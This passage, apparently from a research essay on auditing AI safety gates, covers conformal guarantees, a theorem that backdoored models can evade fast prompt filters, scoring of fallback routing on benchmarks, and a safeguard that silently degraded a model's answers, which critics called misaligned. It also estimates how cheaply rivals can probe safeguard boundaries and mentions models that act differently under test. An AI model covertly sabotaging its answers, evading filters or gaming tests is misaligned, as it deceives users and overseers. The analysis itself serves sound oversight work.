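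Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers, and in 75% of cases the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The test queries and the "deployment" queries always came from the same source, and nobody adapted the queries to the model's answers.

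*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the idea to any measure of how close a system comes to failure. It proves that the forecast can be far too low when a rare kind of input occurs in deployment but not in the test set. If one query in 100,000 belongs to a kind that always fails, a sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none, and the ten highest scores then do not reflect that kind of failure. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast underestimated the chance of an answer beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested. The paper's remedy is to train models so that their failures are easier to forecast, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings.

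Sampling enough answers to measure tiny probabilities is also expensive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the cost by sampling from a version of the model that steering has made less safe. Harmful answers then turn up more often, and the method gives each one less weight to correct for this. If P(o) is the normal model's probability of giving answer o and Q(o) is the unsafe version's, then

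$$P(\text{harmful}) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim Q}\left[\frac{P(o)}{Q(o)}\,\mathbf{1}\{o \text{ is harmful}\}\right]$$

An auditor with access to a gate could apply the same kind of forecast to its scores on harmful requests, extrapolating from the lowest scores to estimate how many such requests it would take for one to score below the threshold. The forecast would apply to more requests of the same kinds, but not to a new kind of attack.

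### A guarantee and its condition

Conformal risk control sets a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, whereas forecasts can be wrong by any amount. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that the guarantee needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, only a calibration set of examples exchangeable with future ones. Examples are exchangeable if every order in which they might arrive is equally likely, as with independent random draws from one source.

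For a gate, the calibration set could be n labelled harmful requests. Let m(t) be the number that the gate misses at threshold t, and let α be the highest acceptable chance of a miss. The developer picks the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{m(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The chance that the gate misses the next harmful request is then at most α. If the n calibration requests and the next request are exchangeable, the next request is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places when they are all ranked by score. The gate misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest m + 1 places, which has probability (m + 1)/(n + 1).

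With 1,000 labelled harmful requests and a limit of α = 1%, the gate may miss up to nine. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 labelled harmful requests and no misses, and calculation cannot replace these labelled examples.

The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and future requests, so one unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold with a miss rate above α. A related method, Learn-Then-Test, limits this risk by choosing a threshold that keeps the miss rate below α with a stated confidence. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how the method uses a series of statistical tests to make this choice. Neither guarantee applies to each language or subject separately unless the developer calibrates for each one. The version above also does not limit false positives.

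Exchangeability fails as soon as the mix of harmful requests changes. The damage depends on the total variation distance D, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new mixes give to any set of inputs. D is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. The chance of a miss can rise to

$$P(\text{miss}) \le \alpha + D$$

If 5% of harmful requests are of a new kind, a 1% guarantee weakens to about 6%. An attacker who sends only the new kind raises D to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

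*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports this pattern in controls on the tools that AI agents use. When the researchers kept the thresholds fixed and shifted the mix of inputs, larger shifts led to more violations. They suggest using recent traffic to estimate the size of the shift and recalibrating before violations exceed the limit. In one gradual shift, thresholds set separately for each role in a tool call kept violations between 0.5% and 1.0% through all nine stages. This supports calibrating by region when the shift changes how common the regions are but not what they contain.

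### What the filtering theorem rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some failures of this kind are undetectable to any external filter that runs much faster than the model. Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output but that no such filter can distinguish from the innocent ones.

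The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a long computation, even with many computers working in parallel. The standard example is to calculate

$$r^{2^t} \bmod N$$

where N is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, while everyone else seems to need t squarings, one after another. In the proof, the model has time to solve the puzzle and the cheaper filter doesn't.

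The other versions rely on different cryptographic assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and "polynomial-time" roughly means any filter that is practical to run:

| What is filtered | Assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Prompts, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time filters |
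| Prompts, if the model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time filters |
| Answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient filters, including some slower than the model |

All four results show that such a model exists, but none shows that a given commercial model is one. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their main proof behaves in a contrived way, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Their argument is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any deployed gate.

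The theorems also don't cover some common designs. They concern filters without access to the model's internals, so they don't apply to a probe that reads activations. The prompt theorems don't rule out using a second filter that reads the answer. The answer theorem uses a kind of harm that no efficient filter can recognise, and Ball and colleagues note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. Constitutional Classifiers++ reads activations and scores the answer as the model writes it, so the main theorem doesn't rule it out, though it doesn't show that the system works either.

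Ball and colleagues' theorems support the claim that no low-compute external prompt filter works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside the model can't make it safe. It still means that an auditor can't certify such a filter once for use with every model. Monitoring for unusual prompts won't solve this problem, because in the proof no test that the filter has time to run can distinguish adversarial prompts from ordinary ones.

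### Measuring how far an audit carries

An auditor can estimate whether results carry over by leaving out a whole source, language or range of lengths while the developer trains the gate and sets the threshold, and then testing on what was left out. The audit should report the worst result next to the average, since Fomin's accuracy gaps ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on the collection. It should claim carry-over only for the kinds of change it tested. *UniGuard* (2026) limits its claims in this way for a guard that works on prompts, answers and records of agents' actions. It claims better generalisation across those formats, but explicitly not to new safety domains or policies.

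The next measurement is how closely the test inputs resemble live traffic. An auditor can train a classifier to tell the two apart, using equal numbers of each. If it is right with probability A on fresh examples, the distance between the two mixes is at least

$$D \ge 2A - 1$$

An accuracy of 60% means a distance of at least 0.2, which is enough to make a 1% conformal guarantee nearly worthless. An accuracy near 50% is encouraging but doesn't prove the mixes are the same, since a better classifier might find a difference. For a guarantee about misses, both samples must consist of harmful requests, which are hard to collect from live traffic.

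The most direct check is to predict a gate's performance before it goes into service. The auditor would state the expected false-positive rate for each subject and the expected catch rate for each kind of harmful request, each with a margin of error. A month later, someone else would label a new sample and compare the results with the predictions. If the false-positive rate is 0.05%, about 200,000 harmless exchanges should produce 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

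Misses are much harder to check this way. If 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the gate misses 5% of those, a random sample contains, on average, one miss in every two million exchanges. The auditor would have to run a slower, more accurate guard over the exchanges that didn't trigger the gate and have people read the most suspicious ones. New red-teamers would also need to attack the gate each time, because attackers' methods change faster than ordinary traffic. If auditors published such predictions and their outcomes for a few dozen gates, developers could see how far results usually drift in a month and decide how often to repeat an audit.

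## Should safeguards be on or off during the assessment?

Before testing a model with conditional controls, an auditor has to decide whether to leave them on. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic made that choice test by test, which was possible because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one set of weights. The card's summary table has scores for both configurations on only four benchmarks. On three of them (two sets of programming problems and a test of operating a desktop computer), the scores differ by half a point or less. On the fourth, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line coding, Fable 5 scored 3.7 points lower than Mythos 5.

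### The case for each

Testing the bare model shows what it can do if a gate fails or is removed, which can happen without a jailbreak. Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. Classifiers on Anthropic's servers wouldn't protect a stolen copy. Results for the bare model also stay valid for longer, because its weights are fixed while the developer can retrain the gate at any time.

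Even a bare model refuses some requests because of its training, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than inability. For its expert tests on biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model refuse. It expected this version to perform similarly to the final Mythos 5 but didn't compare the two directly. Since "safeguards off" can mean either a bare model that still refuses some requests or a helpful-only version, auditors should specify which one they tested.

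*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that a score measured with safeguards off describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't use, and this is the case for leaving safeguards on. Only a test of the public system can reveal false alarms, a poor fallback model, or problems when one model takes over from another partway through a task. The score with safeguards off is a reasonable upper limit on what the public system can do, but not on how badly it can behave, because a different model gives some of the answers.

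### Two behavioural audits

Anthropic's main behavioural audit used AI models as investigators, which played users, set up scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Another model graded the results. Two investigators each worked through about 1,450 written instructions, for a total of about 2,900 investigations of the bare model.

The audit with safeguards on was much smaller, with about 440 investigations, all on scenarios meant to elicit misuse, and a single investigator limited to 50 actions. Anthropic found Fable 5 less susceptible to misuse overall than Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, which it tested behind their own classifiers. But in over half of the transcripts, requests to Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. The scores therefore combine the behaviour of two models, and Anthropic doesn't separate the transcripts that contain a fallback from those that don't. The difference could come from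 Fable 5's answers, from the switch to Opus 4.8, or from both.

The smaller audit also provides little evidence about ordinary work. The main audit's measures included whether the model falsely claims to have finished a task and whether it uses software tools recklessly, but Anthropic has no matching results for the served system. A small audit is more likely to miss rare failures. A problem that appears in 1 of 500 investigations would turn up about six times in 2,900 investigations, but probably no more than once in 440.

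For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic ran its full standard audit on the served system, not only the misuse scenarios. It used about 720 investigations, compared with about 4,100 on the bare model. Fallbacks made behaviour slightly worse on several measures because the models that took over were less well aligned than Fable 5.1. Anthropic points out that these models are also less capable of giving dangerous help. A model that is somewhat more willing to help but much less able may well be safer on questions about weapons, but lower capability does not make up for worse behaviour on questions of honesty.

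The two configurations compared in that audit differed both in their cyber classifiers and in what happened when a classifier fired. In one, Anthropic ran Mythos 5.1 with every classifier except the cyber ones, and the remaining classifiers could end a conversation but not hand it to another model. To isolate the effect of fallback to another model, an auditor would keep the classifiers the same and change only what happens when one fires.

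### Three scores on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, and Anthropic ran each one five times per configuration, for 445 trials:

| Configuration | Score |
|---|---|
| Bare model (Mythos 5) | 88.0% |
| Fallback model alone (Opus 4.8) | 82.7% |
| Served system (Fable 5) | 84.3% |

In 20.9% of the served system's trials, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. If those trials had scored like Opus 4.8's average and the others like Mythos 5's, the served system would have scored

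$$0.791 \times 88.0 + 0.209 \times 82.7 \approx 86.9$$

The actual score was 2.6 points lower, which is about 12 trials.

One possible reason is that the classifiers flagged harder tasks. Difficulty alone wouldn't cause the gap, though. If the served system matches the bare model whenever the gate doesn't fire, then

$$\text{served} = \text{bare} - f\,\Delta$$

where f is the share of trials that fell back and Δ is how much worse those trials went than they would have with the bare model. Tasks that are equally harder for both models leave Δ unchanged. Here Δ is 3.7 / 0.209, or about 18 points, while Mythos 5's average lead over Opus 4.8 is only 5.3. So the flagged tasks would have to be ones on which Mythos 5 has an unusually large lead.

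That is plausible for anything close to hacking. When Anthropic asked the models to exploit flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The classifiers presumably flagged much milder tasks on Terminal-Bench, but even a small part of Mythos 5's lead would be enough.

Switching models midway could also make the results worse, because Opus 4.8 inherits another model's plan and half-written files and may waste effort working out what they are for. Anthropic should already have the data to check this, since it ran Opus 4.8 from the start on the same 89 tasks. If Opus 4.8 does better on the flagged tasks when it starts them itself, the handover is hurting its performance.

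Chance could explain the gap as well. If each trial is an independent pass or fail, the standard error of a score p over n trials is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.5 points for the bare model, 1.7 for the served system and 1.8 for Opus 4.8. The standard error of the 2.6-point gap is about 2.1 points. A gap of at least 2.6 points in either direction would occur by chance about 23% of the time. Even a gap at least as large as the 3.7-point drop from the bare model to the served system would occur about 11% of the time if the two were equally good.

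These estimates probably overstate the noise for this set of tasks, because a task that a model always or never solves adds no randomness between attempts. Comparing the configurations task by task would take advantage of this. Without that comparison, Anthropic would need roughly 2,400 trials per configuration to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 2.6 points.

### Does the served system add cyber capability?

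Anthropic published no cyber capability scores for Fable 5. It reasoned that the classifiers fired consistently across all its cyber tests, so Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks. It concluded that Fable 5 provides no uplift over Opus 4.8 in this area.

ExploitBench is the best test of this reasoning. A model gets up to 300 turns to build an exploit for a vulnerable version of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to taking full control. Mythos 5 reached 10.75 milestones on average and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average.

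The three runs that the classifiers missed hardly affect the average. Even if each gained the full difference of about five milestones, the overall average would rise by only 0.04.

The delay is a bigger problem. The stronger model works for an average of 27 turns before the classifiers flag the run, and under fallback Opus 4.8 continues from whatever it has produced. Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 starting from nothing, so that score doesn't show how far it would get with a head start. The average could also include some much longer delays. If the classifiers flagged 90% of runs after about 8 turns and the rest after 200, the average would still be 27, but in one run in ten the stronger model would have used two-thirds of the budget.

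Anthropic doesn't report how many milestones the runs had reached when the classifiers fired, or how the delays were distributed. It could settle the question by having Opus 4.8 continue from each handover point and comparing the results with its runs from scratch. The Terminal-Bench result weakly supports Anthropic's position, because a head start from the stronger model didn't bring the flagged trials close to the bare model's level. But Terminal-Bench tasks were mostly ordinary coding, and exploits may depend more on one good early idea.

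In September, Anthropic repeated the no-uplift conclusion for Fable 5.1, but this time it looks too broad. The new safeguards deliberately let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. On Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 produced at least a crash on 78.7% of targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 in June. If the safeguards let users do the searching part, users probably get more from Fable 5.1 than from Opus 4.8. The practical effect may be small, because Claude Opus 5, which is also generally available, scored 79.4%.

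The choice of fallback model also matters. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for cyber requests, although it used Opus 5 for biology in its audit of the served system. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced working exploits in 52.4% of trials, about six times Opus 4.8's rate in June. Sending flagged cyber requests to Opus 5 would have made the served system much more capable without any change to Fable 5.1 or its gate.

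### How outside testers score a fallback

Most outside testers can use only the served system, so they have to decide how to score an answer from the fallback model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) uses two methods. The benchmarking company ran the model with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, then recalculated the scores with every fallback-assisted task counted as a failure. The last two columns below follow from its figures if each attempt simply passes or fails:

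| Benchmark | Attempts with a fallback | Score | Score with fallbacks as failures | Passed without a fallback | Passed with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 211 of 244 (86%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 28 of 67 (42%) | 32 of 195 (16%) |

SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. On SRE Bench, the 22.9% mostly measures the fallback models. The 42% measures Fable 5.1 alone, but only on the quarter of attempts that its classifiers didn't flag, which may have been the easier ones.

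Figures like these do put limits on the bare model's score. It can't have failed more than all of the fallback-assisted attempts, or fewer than none of them. If u is the score with fallbacks counted as failures and f is the share of attempts with a fallback, then, apart from chance variation,

$$u \le \text{bare} \le u + f$$

The range for Terminal-Bench is 79.0% to 87.6%, which is still useful. The range for SRE Bench is 10.7% to 85.1%, so an outsider learns almost nothing about how well the underlying model can do on it.

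Artificial Analysis (2026), another benchmarking company, included fallback answers in its scores for Fable 5.1 and reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output. Its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score was 91.4%, compared with 85.0% from Vals AI. Both companies ran the model at maximum effort with the two Opus models as fallbacks, so other differences between their setups changed the score as much as Vals AI's decision to count fallbacks as failures. Comparing one company's bare score with another's served score would therefore be unwise.

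The benchmark company Mercor tested Fable 5 in June and again after it returned in July with a new cyber classifier. *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, whose answers counted toward the score. The score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from a system's logs and other records, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Scores for building and connecting systems fell by 2 points, and scores on a separate test of professional office work hardly changed.

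Mercor doesn't give a fallback rate, but the 19-point drop in July allows a rough estimate. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reported that Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 26 points on fault diagnosis in June. If runs that switched scored like Opus 4.8 and few switched in June, then about 19/26 of the July runs, or three-quarters, switched. If switching midway itself lowered scores, the estimate would be lower. Vals AI's 74% fallback rate on related work makes the estimate plausible, although that rate was for the next model.

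Some testers use no fallback, so a blocked request produces an empty answer. The testers behind PeerRank, a small benchmark in which models grade one another's answers, did this in July. According to *PeerRank · Model Evaluation* (2026), Fable 5 came first in creative writing and reasoning but ninth of ten on factual questions, after refusing four basic biology questions such as how DNA differs from RNA. The testing software had recorded all 110 calls as successes because a refusal arrived as a valid but empty response. The testers found the problem only by rerunning the questions and reading the stop reason the system returned. In another July run, described in *Claude Fable 5 beat everyone and lost* (2026), Fable 5 had the highest win rate of the four models but finished third, again with four refused answers.

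Scoring these answers as failures reflects what developers get from the Messages API with its default settings, which is no answer. It misrepresents Anthropic's apps, where Opus would have answered. A tester should choose the scoring rule that matches how its readers use the model, or publish scores for both the API and the apps.

### What to publish with a score

A report should give the bare and served scores side by side, using the same tasks and setup. The fallback model's own score is also worth including because the Terminal-Bench calculation requires it. If the bare model isn't available, the tester can publish the served score with and without credit for fallbacks.

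The report should give the fallback rate and its unit next to the scores. Anthropic counted the share of sessions at launch and the share of trials on Terminal-Bench. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted tasks and found fallbacks on 2% of those in a benchmark of office work, but in September it counted output tokens. If a long job switches models near the end, the whole job counts as a fallback when measured by trials, but only a small share of it does when measured by tokens. For tasks with many turns, the report should also include when the switch happened and what the first model had achieved by then.

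Mercor's two scores are listed under the same model name but differ by about 10 points, so a report needs to state the gate's version as well as the model's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of the same kind, Anthropic reported 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The software company Vellum attributes the difference to earlier, less precise cyber safeguards that intervened on some tasks. A customer with the newer gate might therefore see a smaller gap, but measuring it would require rerunning the same tasks with that gate.

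## Should users be told when a safeguard acts?

A tester can report a fallback rate only if each fallback leaves a visible record. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards left no visible record. If a user asked for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or building the software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), Fable 5 would still answer, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

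Anthropic disclosed this on page 13 of the 319-page system card. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which the company has since replaced. The safeguard would limit Fable 5's effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, adding steering vectors, or fine-tuning a small number of weights. It would not switch models and would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

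If those organisations accounted for all the affected requests and sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened at least 30% of what they sent. With ten times the average traffic, the share would have been about 3%.

The stated aim was to avoid helping other developers build systems as risky as Anthropic's without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical barrier would also hinder people who ignored the terms.

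### Criticism and reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, made the fullest argument in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the cybersecurity and biology safeguards oversensitive, but considered them legitimate because they notify users when they act. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier here too. The inconsistency made him suspect that the company was protecting its market position.

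Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "shockingly hostile". In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) also quotes him complaining that it strengthened the case for seeing AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Willison disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

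Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared that the safeguard would hold back the use of AI against cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

Anthropic backed down late Wednesday evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did. On Thursday, the company published a revised system card with a note of the change.

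The reversal addressed the complaint about secrecy but left the restriction in place. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. Anthropic also gave a new reason for keeping the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, quotes a spokesperson who said the restriction would stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

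Anthropic's revised card says that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what the company calls apparent distress in the model. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and internal probes, and found that the model showed no more distress with the launched version than without the safeguard. The company also showed Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed the models. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback but still has some concerns about it.

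The distress is hard to interpret, but the reasoning failures matter to an auditor either way. An intervention meant to make answers somewhat worse can break them instead, and a user unaware of the safeguard would mistake the result for an ordinary bug. Anthropic's reassurance about the launched version covers distress but not the rate of reasoning failures.

### Why a developer might hide a safeguard

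In the statement Willison quotes, Anthropic said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and safely. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, with very few false positives.

Notices make it easier for a rival to find where a safeguard starts to act. Suppose a rival has 1,000 versions of a request, ordered from harmless to plainly forbidden. If every block comes with a notice, the rival can halve the range with each request and find the boundary in about 10 requests. Without notices, the rival has to judge from the quality of the answers. If normal answers solve a task 80% of the time and weakened ones 50%, telling them apart takes roughly 15 tries at each of those 10 versions, or about 150 in total. If weakened answers still work 70% of the time, it takes over 100 tries at each version.

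A developer who announces every block should therefore expect people to find the boundary, and needs a safety margin wide enough that it also blocks some honest users' requests. The Understanding AI article reports that on the day after Fable 5 launched, its visible safeguards sent the question "What is protein?" to the older model. When Anthropic announced the switch to visible safeguards for AI development, it warned that users might see more false positives there too. On this view, keeping safeguards secret avoids interfering with most honest researchers.

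The reasoning is sound, but secrecy protects least against the rivals it was meant to stop. Lambert gives Fable 5's price as $50 per million output tokens, so 150 answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost about $75. Any company that trains frontier models can afford many times that and employs people who measure model performance. It would also have known to look, since Anthropic had announced the safeguard. A graduate student who gets one disappointing answer is much less likely to work out what happened. Anthropic could have made the weakening harder to detect by making it milder, but then it would have slowed rivals less.

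### What secrecy costs honest users

A hidden safeguard may have fewer false positives, but each one does more damage. If n is the number of false positives and c the average cost of one to the user, honest users are better off with the hidden version only if

$$n_{\text{hidden}}\, c_{\text{hidden}} < n_{\text{visible}}\, c_{\text{visible}}$$

Suppose the visible version wrongly flags ten times as many requests as the hidden one, and after each notice the user spends five minutes rewording the request or trying another model. The hidden version is still worse if an unnoticed bad answer wastes more than 50 minutes on average. A subtle flaw in training code could easily waste days. Engadget reports that users also worried about paying for answers that Anthropic had weakened. Anthropic's statement gives no false-positive rate for either version, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation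 with real numbers.

Hidden safeguards also distort measurement, because a weakened answer looks like a limit of the model. Vals AI could tell which of Fable 5.1's attempts had used a fallback, so it could recalculate the scores with those attempts counted as failures. Evaluators can't make that correction when the intervention is hidden. Critics cited by Understanding AI worried that academics would be unable to benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest. The distortion would have been greatest in tests of whether AI can do AI research, because those tasks most resemble the ones the safeguard targeted. An outside group testing Fable 5 might have concluded that automated AI research was further away than it was, which is a dangerous mistake for anyone planning safety measures.

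Users can't appeal an intervention they don't know about, which also deprives the developer of information about its mistakes. The notice about the protein question meant the author could report the switch, and by the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally. A false positive from the hidden safeguard would probably have gone unreported, so even Anthropic would have had trouble checking the claim of "very few false positives".

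Users also become suspicious of answers that the safeguard never touched. Suppose it weakens the answers to 3% of a researcher's requests, and half of the weakened answers are bad, compared with 10% of the normal ones. About 13% of the bad answers are then weakened ones. The researcher can't tell which, and so has a reason to distrust every bad answer.

Together, these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of a narrower safeguard. Anthropic could have delayed the restriction until a visible classifier was ready, or launched with a broad visible classifier and refined it, as it did for biology.

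### OpenAI's model routing

OpenAI had faced similar complaints nine months earlier. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through a problem before they answer. The announcement did not promise to tell users when this happened.

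By late September, paying subscribers had noticed the switches. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides", and reports that users had no way to turn them off. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing the system on "sensitive and emotional topics", that it switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went beyond the acute distress in the original announcement.

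The complaints did not change the rule on disclosure. In the October 3 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said it was redirecting many of these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant, and repeated that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The entries up to August 2026 mention no automatic notice. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which some of the complaining subscribers had wanted to keep using, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

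Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and many affected users may have had no reason to suspect one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. Because such messages are so rare, many of the people whose messages the router diverted were probably not in distress, and a notice would have let them object.

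OpenAI has a better case than Anthropic had for not telling users, because it switched models to give a more helpful answer, while Anthropic intended its answer to be worse. Telling someone that they seem distressed could also do harm. But a small label naming the model that answered would tell the user about the switch without that risk.

OpenAI also routes requests for security reasons. It launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026, with classifiers that sent traffic showing signs of suspicious cyber activity to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted". A week after the launch, a user noticed that the tool was slower and felt different, checked its logs, and found that GPT-5.2 was answering (*GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, 2026).

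OpenAI was still introducing the notices in stages. According to its *Cyber Safety* page, a test version of the command-line tool displayed one, and the other clients would do so within days. The page also told users how to report false positives. By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a developer's blog, described the system as including a rerouting notice. Until the notices arrived, a Codex user was no better informed than a Fable 5 user would have been. But OpenAI seems to have switched on the routing before it finished the notices, while Anthropic designed its safeguard to have none.

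OpenAI now uses an explicit error in its programming interface. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that flagged traffic can lead to a seven-day loss of access, during which requests return the code "cyber_policy". Customers can ask support to restore access sooner. These rules cover GPT-6 Cyber, whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI rates as Critical. So OpenAI is willing to show that a safeguard has acted even on a model it considers very dangerous, although it also limits who can use that model.

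| Safeguard | What the company announced | What users saw at first | What changed after complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sensitive conversations | Routing in cases such as acute distress | The model's name, if they asked | A different destination model, with the same rule on disclosure |
| Codex, cyber requests | Possible effects on security work | A notice in some clients only | Notices extended to more clients |
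| Fable 5, frontier AI development | Weakened answers without notice | Nothing | A visible fallback, or a reason for the refusal |

OpenAI had already planned the Codex notices when it wrote the Cyber Safety page, so complaints may not have caused that change.

### Users, auditors and the public

The word "visible" covers several things that a developer could disclose, and the case for secrecy is much stronger for some than for others:

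| Audience | That the safeguard exists and what it does | That it acted on a given request | Scores, thresholds and detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Yes, for their own requests | No |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes, from logs | Yes, in confidence |
| Public | Yes | Totals only | No |

The risk of probing justifies withholding scores and thresholds from users, but not passing off a weakened answer as the model's best. A developer who wants to keep detection secret can record suspicious requests, answer them normally, and close the account later. This gives a rival little immediate feedback and corrupts nobody's research. Building a frontier model takes months and a great many requests, so the developer could act on the pattern instead of on each message. This would be a poor way to handle a request where one answer could do serious harm, but the developer can refuse those requests,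 and users can see a refusal anyway.

The concern that disclosure helps people probe a safeguard mostly doesn't apply to auditors, because their access can be confidential. Auditors who weren't told about a safeguard would attribute its effects to the model, which would defeat the purpose of the audit. Anthropic's revised card describes giving external evaluators versions with and without harmlessness training, but that description doesn't mention the hidden safeguard. Many people who examine these models have no formal role and only an ordinary account. For them, the notice to users is also the main audit record, so it should appear in the response data as well as on the screen.

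The public needs to know which subjects a safeguard covers, what the intervention does, how much traffic it affects and why it exists, but not the detailed rules. Anthropic's reasons for this safeguard included the pace of AI development, its own terms of service and national security, while critics suspected commercial advantage. Totals by subject and type of customer would help outsiders judge which of these motives best explains who gets blocked. In the original card, Anthropic estimated the affected share of traffic at 0.03%, but in the revised card it writes only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

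Anthropic told the public about the hidden safeguard on the day it launched, and critics could object only because of that disclosure. A company that had said nothing might have escaped criticism. As long as such disclosure is voluntary, other developers may learn from this episode to publish less, so there is a good case for requiring every developer to report any safeguard that deliberately weakens answers.

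## Could a conditional control hide inconsistent behaviour?

A rule that developers must report such safeguards works only if someone can detect omissions. An audit can miss inconsistent behaviour in three ways. A developer can build a switch that makes a system behave well under test. A control can suppress a fault on the kinds of input that testers use but not on others, even if nobody intended this. The model itself can detect that it is being tested and act differently from usual.

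### Volkswagen's switch

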